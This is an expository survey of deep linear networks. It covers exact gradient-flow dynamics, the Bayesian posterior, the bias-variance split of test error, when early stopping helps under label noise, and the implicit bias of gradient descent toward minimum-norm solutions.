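# Generalisation in deep linear networks: exact training dynamics and the Bayesian posterior

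## Deep linear networks, gradient descent and the posterior

A deep linear network is a neural network with no nonlinear step between its layers. An ordinary network alternates two operations: it multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function only the multiplications remain, and the output is

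f(x) = W(L+1) W(L) ⋯ W(2) W(1) x.

Here x is an input with N0 coordinates, and L is the number of hidden layers, each with N units. The product of all the matrices is a single matrix called the end-to-end map. For a network with one output, the case that matters most below, this map is a vector θ with N0 entries. The prediction is the dot product θ·x, so even with fifty layers the network can only compute functions that ordinary linear regression can also compute.

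In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the deep linear network as linear in its inputs but highly nonlinear in the weights that training adjusts. They include it among the deep learning settings that theorists can often solve exactly. This makes it a test case for why networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well on new inputs, a well-known puzzle. Some researchers follow the weights through gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Others set training aside and study the posterior, the probability distribution of the weights that fit the data. It is not obvious that the two approaches describe the same network.

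### Why training is nonlinear

The smallest example has one input coordinate, one hidden unit and one output, so the network multiplies x by a number a and then by a number b. Suppose the correct map is multiplication by s. Up to a constant factor, the training error, or loss, is

E(a, b) = ½(s − ab)².

With a single weight w in place of ab, the loss would be a parabola with one lowest point. With the product ab, the loss is not convex. When s = 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), has loss ½. A convex function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph. The origin is a saddle point because the slope there is zero in every direction, but the loss falls along a = b and rises along a = −b. Cohen and Razin (2024) give the general argument in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. With at least one hidden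 layer, the gradient is zero when all weights are zero. If the loss were convex, that point would be a global minimum, so the loss is non-convex unless the zero map happens to be the best fit.

Theorists usually replace gradient descent by gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights obey differential equations. A single weight would follow dw/dt = s − w and approach s exponentially. The pair follows

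da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

How fast each weight changes depends on the other weight, so both change very slowly near the origin. Training therefore begins with a long plateau, then accelerates as the weights grow. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, note that simulations of nonlinear networks show similar plateaus and sudden improvements.

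The singular value decomposition carries this picture over to matrices. It writes any matrix as a sum

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the strengths satisfy s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The matrix turns each v into the matching u, stretched by s. Saxe and colleagues apply the decomposition to the input-output correlation matrix, the sum of yxᵀ over all training examples with input x and label y. Each term is a mode, and its strength s measures how strongly the data link that input direction to that output direction. If the inputs are whitened (rescaled so that their correlation matrix is the identity) and the initial weights line up with the modes, every mode follows the two equations above with its own a, b and s, and the exact solutions start from there.

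A non-convex loss can have poor local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck even though better weights exist elsewhere. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the loss of a linear network with one hidden layer has none. Exactly one end-to-end map minimises the loss, and every point where the gradient is zero but the network computes a different map is a saddle. They assumed that the input correlation matrix is invertible and that the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions has distinct, non-zero eigenvalues, conditions they considered easy to meet in practice.

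An example with whitened inputs illustrates the result. Suppose there are three modes, of strengths 3, 2 and 1, and the network has a single hidden unit, which is enough to represent one mode. The gradient vanishes when the network represents exactly one mode at full strength, or none. Representing the strongest mode leaves a loss of ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5, plus the error that no linear map could remove. On the same basis, representing the middle mode leaves 5, and the weakest 6.5. These last two points are saddles, because the network can still lower its loss by turning the hidden unit towards a stronger mode. The best map is unique, but many choices of weights produce it, because (AC)(C⁻¹B) = AB for any two weight matrices A and B and any invertible matrix C.

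Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended the theorem to any depth and any widths. He also found that some saddles become flatter once a network has two or more hidden layers. In the scalar case with two hidden layers, the loss is ½(s − abc)², and its first and second derivatives are all zero at the origin. Moving along a = b = c = ε changes the loss by only about sε³, so gradient descent can stay near the origin for a long time.

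Kawaguchi's proof assumes that the inputs span all N0 dimensions, which requires at least N0 examples. The survey by Wendin and Altafini (2025), *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, reports a version of the result for any convex differentiable loss, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. A network with one output always meets this condition, so it has no poor local minima even with fewer than N0 examples.

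### Many maps fit the same data

Generalisation concerns the test error, the average squared error on new inputs from the same source, whereas the landscape results concern the training error. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why good generalisation is puzzling here. Classical learning theory guarantees that training error is a fair guide to test error when the class of functions a model can represent is limited enough. In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones, and popular deep networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly. The same networks, trained on the true labels, predicted new images well. The classical guarantee does not cover models this flexible, so their good generalisation must depend on which of the many perfect fits training selects.

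Most of the surplus weights in a deep linear network do not harm generalisation. With N0 = N = 100, two hidden layers and one output, the network has 20,100 weights, but θ has only 100 entries. Many weight settings therefore give the same θ and the same prediction on every input. Generalisation becomes difficult when the number of training examples, P, is smaller than N0, because different vectors θ can then fit the same data but give different predictions on new inputs.

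One training example with two coordinates is enough to see this. Let the input be (1, 2) and its label 5. A vector θ fits if θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5, and the solutions are

θ = (1, 2) + c(2, −1), for any number c.

The squared length of θ is 5 + 5c², which is smallest at c = 0. The vector (1, 2) is therefore the minimum-norm interpolant, the smallest linear map in Euclidean norm that fits every training example exactly. It equals the training input only by coincidence. The direction (1, 2) is a seen direction, and all the solutions give the same prediction along it. The perpendicular direction (2, −1) is unseen. A new input (2, −1) receives the prediction 5c, which can be any number, and the input (3, 1), which is the sum of (1, 2) and (2, −1), receives 5 + 5c.

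The inputs of the P examples form the columns of a matrix X. The left singular vectors of X with non-zero singular values are the seen directions, and there are at most P of them. The remaining directions, of which there are at least N0 − P, are unseen, and the minimum-norm interpolant has no component along them.

In linear regression with no hidden layer, gradient descent never moves θ in an unseen direction. For the single example, the gradient of the loss is (θ·x − 5)x, which is always a multiple of the training input. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and from (2, −1) it ends at (3, 1), with the unseen component unchanged. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) treats the convergence from zero to the minimum-norm interpolant as well known. A network with hidden layers cannot start at exactly zero, because that point is a saddle, so it needs a separate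 analysis.

Whether the minimum-norm interpolant predicts well depends on the parameters that generated the labels and on the units of the inputs. If the labels come from θ = (1, 2), its predictions are perfect. If they come from (5, 0), which also fits the training example, its prediction for the input (2, −1) is wrong by 10. If the second coordinate is instead recorded in units half as large, the training input becomes (1, 4), and the minimum-norm prediction for the same test point changes from 0 to about −1.8. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling a low-norm solution "simple" does not explain why it should generalise. They know of no theorem that connects the norm of an individual model to generalisation without further assumptions about the problem.

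*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterises when the minimum-norm interpolant predicts almost as well as possible despite fitting noisy labels exactly. One condition on the input covariance is that the directions that matter little for prediction greatly outnumber the examples, so that the noise spreads thinly across them.

### Prior, posterior and the parts of the test error

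A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, use a Gaussian prior. In the convention adopted here, every weight is independent with mean zero and variance σ² divided by the input width of its layer. The posterior multiplies the prior by a factor that penalises misfit:

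posterior(W) ∝ prior(W) × exp(−(1/2T) Σ (f(x) − y)²),

where the sum runs over the training examples. The number T is the temperature, a term from statistical physics. At high T, weights that miss the labels keep a good share of the probability. As T goes to zero they lose all of it, and what remains is the prior conditioned on an exact fit. For generic data an exact fit exists whenever α0 = P/N0 is below 1.

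In the scalar network with s = 1, the zero-temperature posterior covers the whole curve ab = 1 and is densest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the weights are smallest. Gradient flow ends at a single point on that curve, determined by its initial weights.

In the two-coordinate example with no hidden layer, each entry of θ has prior variance σ²/2. Conditioning on the label 5 fixes the seen component and does not change the distribution of the unseen component, so θ = (1, 2) + c(2, −1), where c is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/10. The posterior mean is the minimum-norm interpolant. A θ sampled from the posterior also has a random unseen component, so its prediction on the input (2, −1) has mean 0 and variance 2.5σ².

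The expected test error of a posterior sample at an input x splits accordingly:

expected error = (mean prediction − y)² + variance of the prediction.

The first term is the squared bias. Suppose the true map is (3, 1), so the correct label for (2, −1) is 5. The squared bias is then 25, and a posterior sample has an expected error of 25 + 2.5σ². Predicting with the posterior mean removes the variance term, which reduces the error to 25. On the training input, both terms are zero. Li and Sompolinsky found that at zero temperature, hidden layers do not change the mean prediction, and width and depth affect only the variance.

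Statisticians often split error into bias and variance slightly differently. In Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), *Deep Learning*, the predictor is the minimum-norm interpolant, so the weights add no randomness and the variance comes from noise in the labels. In both accounts, the bias is the part of the true map that lies in unseen directions.

That part can be large. If the inputs vary equally in all N0 directions, P examples capture on average a fraction α0 of the squared length of the true θ. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, they miss nine tenths of the squared length on average. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) describes this high bias as a known weakness of the Euclidean minimum-norm choice. Good generalisation then requires that the inputs vary mostly along a few directions and that the true map is concentrated in those directions.

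### Following the trajectory or averaging over the fits

Li and Sompolinsky turned to the posterior because earlier work on training trajectories, they wrote, "had to rely on restrictive assumptions about initial weights" and on simplified data. The criticism is partly fair. Whitened inputs make generalisation especially hard to study, because the input correlation matrix can equal the identity only with at least N0 examples, which leave no input direction unseen. Saxe and colleagues could reply that their solutions closely match simulations started from small random weights, which do not satisfy the assumption about initial weights.

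The posterior calculation makes no assumption about the statistics of inputs or labels. It is exact in the limit where N, N0 and P all grow while α = P/N and α0 stay fixed. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) later gave exact formulas for networks of given depth and widths. However, the posterior calculation replaces the training algorithm with a probability distribution, so a result about the posterior applies to a trained network only if gradient descent reaches weights that predict like a posterior sample.

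With no hidden layer it does. Start gradient flow from a θ drawn from the prior: training corrects the seen component and leaves the unseen one as drawn, which is exactly how the zero-temperature posterior distributes θ. Hidden layers break this equivalence at one identifiable place. Write the network as f(x) = v·W(1)x, where v is the product of all the matrices above the first. Gradient flow never changes how W(1) acts on unseen directions, and conditioning on an exact fit does not change it either. So if training starts from a prior draw and reaches zero error, the mean prediction is the minimum-norm one in both treatments, and the variance in both is

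(σ²/N0) × |x⊥|² × (average of |v|²),

where x⊥ is the unseen part of x. Only the average of |v|² can differ. The posterior sets it by weighing all exact fits against the prior, whereas gradient flow sets it by how far the upper layers happen to grow before the error reaches zero. In practice, moreover, people often start training from weights much smaller than a typical prior draw, and then the variance of the trained network shrinks towards zero while that of the posterior sample stays where it was.

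## Solving gradient descent exactly and following the test error

Gradient flow in a network with one hidden layer obeys two matrix equations:

τ dW(1)/dt = W(2)ᵀ (Σyx − W(2)W(1)Σxx)

τ dW(2)/dt = (Σyx − W(2)W(1)Σxx) W(1)ᵀ

Σyx is the input-output correlation matrix from the previous section, and Σxx is the input correlation matrix (the sum of xxᵀ over the training examples). The training data enter the equations only through these two matrices. The constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The bracket measures how far the end-to-end map is from the best fit. Each layer's update multiplies the bracket by the other layer's weights, so the right-hand sides contain products of up to three weights. This makes the equations hard to solve from an arbitrary starting point, but Saxe and colleagues found a family of starting points from which they can be solved exactly.

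### One equation for each mode

Their first step is whitening. If Σxx is the identity, the bracket shrinks to Σyx − W(2)W(1), and the singular value decomposition of Σyx supplies natural coordinates for both ends of the network. Let aₖ be the vector of N weights leading from the input direction of mode k into the hidden units, and bₖ the vector of N weights leading from the hidden units to the output direction of the same mode. The dot product aₖ·bₖ is the strength with which the network currently represents mode k. For j ≠ k, the product aₖ·bⱼ is an error, because it sends the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another. In these coordinates the first equation becomes

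τ daₖ/dt = (sₖ − aₖ·bₖ) bₖ − Σ (aₖ·bⱼ) bⱼ,

where the sum runs over all j ≠ k. The equation for bₖ has the same form with a and b exchanged. Because of the first term, aₖ and bₖ make each other grow and turn towards each other until their product reaches sₖ. The sum pushes aₖ away from the output weights of every other mode, and this competition is what makes the general problem difficult.

An aligned start removes the competition. Choose perpendicular unit vectors r₁, r₂, … in the space of hidden units, one for each mode, and start both aₖ and bₖ as multiples of rₖ. All products between different modes are then zero. The change in aₖ is a multiple of bₖ, so aₖ stays on the line through rₖ, and the modes never interact. Each mode has only two numbers left, the lengths a and b along its own line, and they follow the equations of the one-unit network:

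τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b, then subtracting, cancels the right-hand sides, so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. If a = b at the start, they stay equal. This is the simplest case of balanced weights. For whole matrices, the balance condition is W(l+1)ᵀW(l+1) = W(l)W(l)ᵀ for each pair of adjacent layers. Small random weights nearly satisfy a = b, because a and b are then the lengths of two random vectors with the same number of small entries.

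Now let u = ab be the represented strength of the mode (a number, unrelated to the singular vectors u₁, u₂, …). The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). When a = b, the factor a² + b² equals 2u, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. If u starts at u0, its solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0).

The curve is a sigmoid. While u is tiny, it grows by the factor e^(2st/τ) but remains negligible compared with s for a long time. It then rises steeply and levels off at s.

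The long plateau depends on both layers starting small. In general, a² + b² = √(c² + 4u²), where c is the conserved difference a² − b². If one layer starts with much larger weights than the other, so that |c| is much larger than 2s, this sum hardly changes during training, and the mode approaches s almost exponentially, as a single weight would.

The solution is useful because it approximates training from an ordinary start. An aligned start is impractical, since it requires the singular vectors of the training data in advance. Saxe and colleagues checked the approximation by training a linear network with 32 hidden units on 32 perpendicular input patterns, each paired with a target of 1,000 features. When training started from small random weights, the strength of each mode closely followed the sigmoid, with some delay while the modes decoupled.

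### Strong modes first

Setting u = s/2 in the solution gives the time at which a mode is half learned:

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1).

With τ = 1, u0 = 0.001 and two modes of strengths 4 and 1, the strong mode is half learned at t = ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04 and the weak one at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak mode has reached only 0.8 per cent of its final strength. The strong mode takes about 0.55 units of time to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength, and the weak one takes about 2.2. The training error therefore falls in two steps, with a plateau between them.

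These steps come entirely from the hidden layer. With whitened inputs and no hidden layer, each mode follows τ dw/dt = s − w, and every mode that starts near zero is half learned at t ≈ 0.69, whatever its strength.

With L hidden layers, a mode has L + 1 numbers, one per weight matrix, and the difference between the squares of any two of them is constant. If all start equal, their product follows

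du/dt = (L + 1) u^(2 − 2/(L+1)) (s − u)/τ.

Integrating this equation from u0 = 0.001 with τ = 1 gives the following half-learning times.

| Hidden layers | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 9.15 |

With one hidden layer, the speed near the origin is proportional to u, so the length of the plateau grows only with the logarithm of 1/u0. With two hidden layers, the speed is proportional to u^(4/3), and the length grows as u0^(−1/3). Reducing u0 from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ therefore roughly doubles the length of the plateau with one hidden layer and makes it about ten times longer with two.

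For very deep networks the exponent approaches 2 and the factor L + 1 speeds up learning in continuous time. But real training takes finite steps, and the largest stable step shrinks roughly as 1/L, which cancels the speed-up. Saxe and colleagues concluded that an arbitrarily deep linear network needs only a finite number of extra iterations, and that this number grows as u0 shrinks. They trained networks of 3 to 100 layers (counting the input and output) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the training time levelled off with depth. This result depends on the aligned start. When the weights started as random Gaussian matrices, training time kept growing with depth, because the product of many such matrices nearly erases most directions and strongly stretches a few. Starting from random orthogonal matrices, which preserve all lengths, avoided the slowdown.

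Everything so far describes gradient flow on the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that in a linear network of depth six, the modes still appear in stages but take longer to learn.

### What noise does to the modes

Training error alone does not determine the error on new inputs. *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) derives the test error by specifying how the labels are generated. A fixed linear network, the teacher, computes a map with only a few modes, and random noise corrupts its outputs. A second network, the student, trains on these noisy labels. The test error is the average squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's noise-free outputs on new inputs,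 divided by the average squared size of the teacher's outputs. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

In the basic version there are as many examples as input dimensions, and the training inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, so Σxx is the identity. The input-output correlation matrix is then the teacher's map plus a noise matrix whose entries have variance 1/N0. The ratio of outputs to inputs, A, is at most 1. When the numbers of outputs and inputs are both large, the singular values of the noise matrix fill the interval from 1 − √A to 1 + √A. On this scale, a teacher mode's true strength, s*, is its signal-to-noise ratio.

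Adding the teacher to the noise has an effect with a sharp threshold, which Lampinen and Ganguli took from random matrix theory. If s* is at most A^(1/4), the teacher mode leaves no usable trace. The largest singular value stays at the edge of the noise, 1 + √A, and the matching singular vectors have no overlap with the teacher's directions. If s* exceeds A^(1/4), one singular value separates from the noise and lies at

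ŝ = √((1 + s*²)(A + s*²)) / s*.

Noise always makes the singular value in the data larger than s*. It also tilts the singular vectors in the data away from the true ones. The overlap O is the cosine of the angle between the true and data input directions times the cosine of the angle between the true and data output directions, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

With as many outputs as inputs, A = 1, the formulas simplify to ŝ = s* + 1/s* and O = 1 − 1/s*², and the threshold is 1. For a true strength of 2, the singular value in the data is 2.5 and the overlap is 0.75. Now suppose that the student has learned this mode with strength s, along the directions found in the data. Its normalised error is

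(s² − 2s·s*·O + s*²) / s*².

The error is 1 at s = 0, falls to its minimum of 0.44 at s = s*O = 1.5, and rises to 0.69 at s = 2.5, where full training ends. The best learned strength is below even the true strength because the student's directions are slightly wrong, so increasing s also increases the output along their incorrect component.

### Why stopping early helps

A student trained to convergence learns the noise modes as well as the teacher's mode. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and at least 100 hidden units, the fully trained map equals the teacher's map plus the entire noise matrix. The noise matrix has 10,000 entries of variance 1/100, so its total squared size is about 100, compared with 4 for the teacher's map. The normalised test error is therefore about 25, far worse than predicting zero every time.

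Stopping gradient descent early can limit how much noise the student fits, because gradient descent learns the modes in order of strength. The student first learns the modes whose singular values stand out from the noise, and the test error falls. It later learns the noise modes, and the test error rises while the training error keeps falling. With u0 = 0.001 and τ = 1, the teacher's mode passes its best strength of 1.5 at t ≈ 1.65, and the strongest noise mode, of strength 2, is half learned at t ≈ 1.90, so the window for stopping is narrow. Smaller initial weights widen it because both times increase with ln(1/u0) and the noise modes grow more slowly. In the limit of very small initial weights, the lowest test error for a teacher with one mode is 1 − O², or 0.44 in the example.

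The best test error, 1 − O², depends on the strength of the teacher's mode and the ratio A, but not on width or depth. Doubling that strength from 2 to 4 lowers the best error from 0.44 to 0.12. Adding hidden units does not change it, as long as the student has at least as many as the teacher has modes. Width matters only if training continues past this minimum. A student with a single hidden unit would end at 0.69, because it has no room for noise modes, while a student with 100 would end near 25. Lampinen and Ganguli concluded that any bound on test error based on the architecture and not the structure of the task must be very loose.

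They tested the theory on students with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, using teachers with one and with three modes. From an aligned start, the simulated training and test errors lay almost exactly on the predicted curves. From random weights, learning lagged slightly, but the lowest test error was nearly the same. With three hidden layers the lag was much longer, because deeper networks take more time to align with the directions in the data, but the lowest test errors still matched. Varying the number of hidden units hardly changed the minimum either. The formulas therefore predict the lowest test error more reliably than when to stop training.

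The task is harder when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. Lampinen and Ganguli studied this case with perpendicular training inputs, which span only part of the input space, so Σxx acts as the identity on the seen directions and as zero on the unseen ones. On average this weakens a teacher mode by a factor of √α0. When inputs, hidden units and outputs are equal in number, the threshold for detecting a mode rises from 1 to α0^(−1/4). With a quarter as many examples as dimensions, a mode must have a strength above 1.41 to be detectable. Simulations with random Gaussian inputs, which are only roughly perpendicular, gave similar results with slightly higher errors, so the findings do not seem to depend on the inputs being exactly perpendicular.

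### Random labels and a better algorithm

The same theory explains why training error can fall more slowly on random labels than on real data, as Arpit and colleagues noticed in 2017. Networks can still fit random labels perfectly, as the experiment by Zhang and colleagues showed. Lampinen and Ganguli replaced the teacher's outputs with random numbers of the same overall variance. This spreads the variance from a few strong modes evenly across all modes, and weaker modes take longer to learn.

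In an example with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one teacher mode of strength 10, the structured data have a leading singular value of 10.1. With u0 = 0.001, the student has half learned this mode at t ≈ 0.46. Random outputs with the same total variance have no singular value above about 2.83, and the same student half learns the fastest of their modes only at t ≈ 1.40. The student learns faster, and is more likely to predict well, when the variance in the data is concentrated in fewer modes.

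Gradient descent is still not the best way to use such data. Suppose A = 1 and the teacher has two modes, of strengths 4 and 2. Their best learned strengths are 3.75 and 1.5. By the time the weaker mode reaches 1.5, the stronger one has almost reached the inflated value of 4.25, so no single stopping time is best for both.

Lampinen and Ganguli therefore proposed an algorithm that does not use gradient descent. It computes the singular value decomposition of Σyx, discards everything inside the noise interval, and recovers the true strength s* from each remaining singular value. It then sets the learned strength to s*O and builds the map directly. In the example with two modes, this gives a normalised error of about 0.184, against about 0.196 for gradient descent at the best stopping time, even without counting error from the noise modes that gradient descent has begun to learn. The algorithm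 is provably never worse than gradient descent in this setting. Its practical use is narrow because it needs the noise level and relies on a linear teacher and whitened inputs. It is more interesting theoretically, because it shows that good generalisation does not depend on gradient descent and that early stopping works here as an imprecise form of shrinkage.

### One output and unwhitened data

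The exact solution of Saxe and colleagues requires Σxx and Σyx to share their input directions. A finite sample of random inputs generally breaks this condition, even if it holds for unlimited data. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, therefore described the training of networks with one output through the eigenvalues λ of Σxx. They used random Gaussian inputs of average squared length 1, without whitening them.

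With no hidden layer, each eigenvector is an independent direction of θ. Let the teacher's weights have variance ω², the student's initial weights ω0², and the label noise ν². A direction with eigenvalue λ contributes on average

(ω² + ω0²) e^(−2λt/τ) + (ν²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ))²

to the test error. The total is the average over all N0 directions, plus the unavoidable noise ν² in the new labels. The first term falls as the student forgets its initial weights and learns the teacher's. The second term rises as it fits the noise. Division by λ makes the noise most harmful in directions along which the training inputs barely vary, and those are also the directions that gradient descent learns last.

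The number of examples determines how many such directions exist. For large N0, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between (√α0 − 1)² and (√α0 + 1)². The smallest is about 0.09 with half as many examples as dimensions, and about 0.17 with twice as many. When there are as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues extend to zero, the factor ν²/λ is unbounded, and long training ruins the predictions. Adding examples can therefore increase the test error of a fully trained model as α0 approaches 1 from below.

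Stopping early removes most of this damage. For a single direction, the best stopping time is

t = (τ/λ) ln(1 + λω²/ν²).

With a signal-to-noise ratio ω²/ν² of 5 and τ = 1, this gives stopping times of 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.1 for λ = 0.1. Early stopping uses one time for all directions, so some loss is inevitable, but it is small. Advani and Saxe compared early stopping with L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared length of θ to the training error. For Gaussian weights and noise, the best such penalty gives the posterior mean, which has the lowest expected error of any method. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, the error of early stopping was within 3 per cent of this optimum at every number of examples they plotted. In this simple model, stopping at the best time gives almost the same predictions as averaging over the posterior.

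The comparison assumes that the student starts at or near zero, because training never removes initial weights in the unseen directions, where λ is zero. If α0 is below 1 and there is little noise, the test error is approximately

(1 − α0)(ω² + ω0²) + ν².

Initial weights as large as the teacher's therefore double the error from the unseen directions, and neither stopping early nor training longer can undo this. When there are clearly more examples than dimensions, there are no unseen directions, and the weights of a fully trained student do not depend on their initial values.

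Hidden layers change the timing more than the pattern. From small random weights, Advani and Saxe found that a deep network with one output behaves almost as if θ = g z, where z is a vector with N0 entries and g is a single number for the combined gain of the upper layers. With one hidden layer the equations are

τ dz/dt = g (c − Σxxθ), τ dg/dt = z·(c − Σxxθ),

where c is the sum of yx over the training examples. The bracket is the same as in linear regression, and the gain g multiplies it for all directions at once. While g is small, all learning is slow, which produces the initial plateau. Directions with small eigenvalues still come last, so early stopping should work about as well as without hidden layers. In simulations at several depths, this reduced system reproduced the test error of the full network closely.

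Large initial weights still cause permanent errors when data are scarce. Training again leaves the unseen part of z unchanged, but θ is z multiplied by g. If g grows from 0.1 to 1, the unseen part of θ ends ten times larger than it began, although no example provided information about it. Smaller initial weights reduce this error but slow learning, because the network starts closer to the saddle at the origin. The reduced system is itself an approximation for small weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, later derived training and test curves for generic random weights.

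### When stopping early brings nothing

The case for early stopping depends on the network being able to fit noise only by spoiling directions it also needs for prediction. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found networks for which this does not seem to hold. Their training set contained 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks, the error on new pictures of cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks, a nonlinear type designed for images, reached their lowest test error after fitting all the random labels, so stopping early brought no visible benefit.

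To explain how this is possible, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved a model with a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. In high dimensions, the kernel matrix of the training examples splits into a linear part and a multiple of the identity. The linear part lets the model learn the rule shared by the examples, while the identity part lets it fit each training label separately, with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. Let κ be the size of the identity part relative to the linear part. By the end of training, the model has learned only a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of a direction with eigenvalue λ, exactly as under L2 regularisation with penalty κ, so it gets this shrinkage without stopping early.

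If κ is too small, the test error reaches its minimum before training ends. If κ is too large, the error keeps falling until the end, but another kernel would do better. At the boundary, the fully trained model has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any time. A deep linear network has no identity part, so any noise it fits goes into θ and affects new predictions. The large benefit of early stopping in Lampinen and Ganguli's calculations therefore comes partly from linearity. How deep convolutional networks reach a favourable balance during training is still unknown.

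### Accuracy can fall before the loss moves

In classification, performance can also be measured by accuracy, the share of inputs assigned to the correct class. The network's output has one coordinate per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest coordinate. Multiplying all outputs by a tiny positive number changes the squared error but not the accuracy. *The Accuracy Well* (Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky, 2026) showed that, from very small initial weights, accuracy can rise steeply, collapse and recover much later. The rise and much of the collapse happen while the loss has barely changed.

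The explanation lies in the part of training that the sigmoid curves render as a flat line. Near the origin, the products of three weights are negligible, and with τ = 1 the equations for a mode reduce to da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, where a and b are again vectors of N weights. If their entries start as independent random numbers of variance w², the average of a·b at time t is

N w² sinh(2st), where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2.

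For small x, sinh(x) is close to x, so early in training every mode grows in proportion to its strength, and the network computes a scaled-down copy of the correct map. If the network is wide enough, this common trend outweighs the random differences between hidden units, and the classifications are already right. For large x, sinh(x) grows exponentially, and the strongest modes become much larger than the rest. With strengths 2 and 1, the stronger mode is 2.04 times as large as the weaker at t = 0.1 and about 55 times as large at t = 2. Classes that depend on the weaker mode may then be misclassified. At the end of training the ratio returns to 2. The aligned solution doesn't reproduce the correct early classifications, because it starts all modes at the same size u0 instead of letting them grow in proportion to their strengths.

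Gusev and colleagues proved an extreme case for one hidden layer. The task is to memorise a random map from p symbols to p symbols, with each input and output symbol given its own coordinate. The strength of a mode is the square root of the number of inputs sharing that output, so the strengths differ. In the limit where the initial weights shrink to zero and then p and N grow in proportion, the accuracy approaches 100 per cent during training, falls towards 0, then returns to 100 per cent and stays there. The recovery requires N to exceed about 0.63p, because a random map uses about 63 per cent of the possible outputs and each needs its own mode. If every output belongs to exactly one input, all modes are equally strong and the accuracy never falls. It also cannot fall without a hidden layer, as long as the final map classifies every training example correctly.

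With two or more hidden layers, the proof covers the early success and the later dominance of one mode, provided that the strongest mode is unique. The probability of this sequence approaches one for two hidden layers, but for more than two the theorem guarantees only a probability of at least one half. It is not known whether the same randomly initialised network must then recover, although a network does recover from an aligned start. The theorems concern accuracy on the training set. In experiments on MNIST, linear networks with one and two hidden layers showed the fall and recovery, but a linear model without hidden layers did not.

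The best time to stop training early therefore depends on the measure used. In some narrow networks trained on random maps, the classifier was substantially more accurate before the loss had visibly changed than at the end of a much longer training run.

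## Which solution gradient descent prefers among those that fit

When there are fewer examples than input dimensions, many end-to-end maps reach zero training error. Gradient descent ends at one of them, and from small initial weights it tends to end at a simple one. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation because it resembles the effect of a penalty on complicated maps, although the loss contains no such penalty. For a network with one output, "simple" means small in Euclidean norm, but researchers have disagreed about what it means for maps with many inputs and outputs.

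### One output: the minimum norm at any depth

Let v again be the row vector obtained by multiplying all the matrices above the first, so that f(x) = vW(1)x. Gradient flow changes the first layer by

τ dW(1)/dt = vᵀ Σ (y − f(x)) xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples. This is the first-layer case of a gradient formula that Cohen and Razin give for every layer. Each row of the right-hand side is a weighted sum of training inputs. If n is an unseen direction, perpendicular to all of them, W(1)n keeps its initial value throughout training.

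Once the training error is zero, the examples determine the seen part of θ. The component along n is vW(1)n, and its size is at most |v| times the initial length of W(1)n. Smaller initial weights reduce that length, while |v| stays bounded. With one output and nearly balanced weights, each matrix has only one sizeable singular value, about |θ|^(1/(L+1)), so |v| is about |θ|^(L/(L+1)).

In the earlier example with training input (1, 2) and label 5, the minimum-norm interpolant is (1, 2), which has length 2.24. The length of v is about 1.50 with one hidden layer, 1.71 with two, and below 2.24 at any depth. Adding layers changes how long training takes, but if W(1)n starts with length 0.001, θ still ends within about 0.0023 of the minimum-norm interpolant at any depth.

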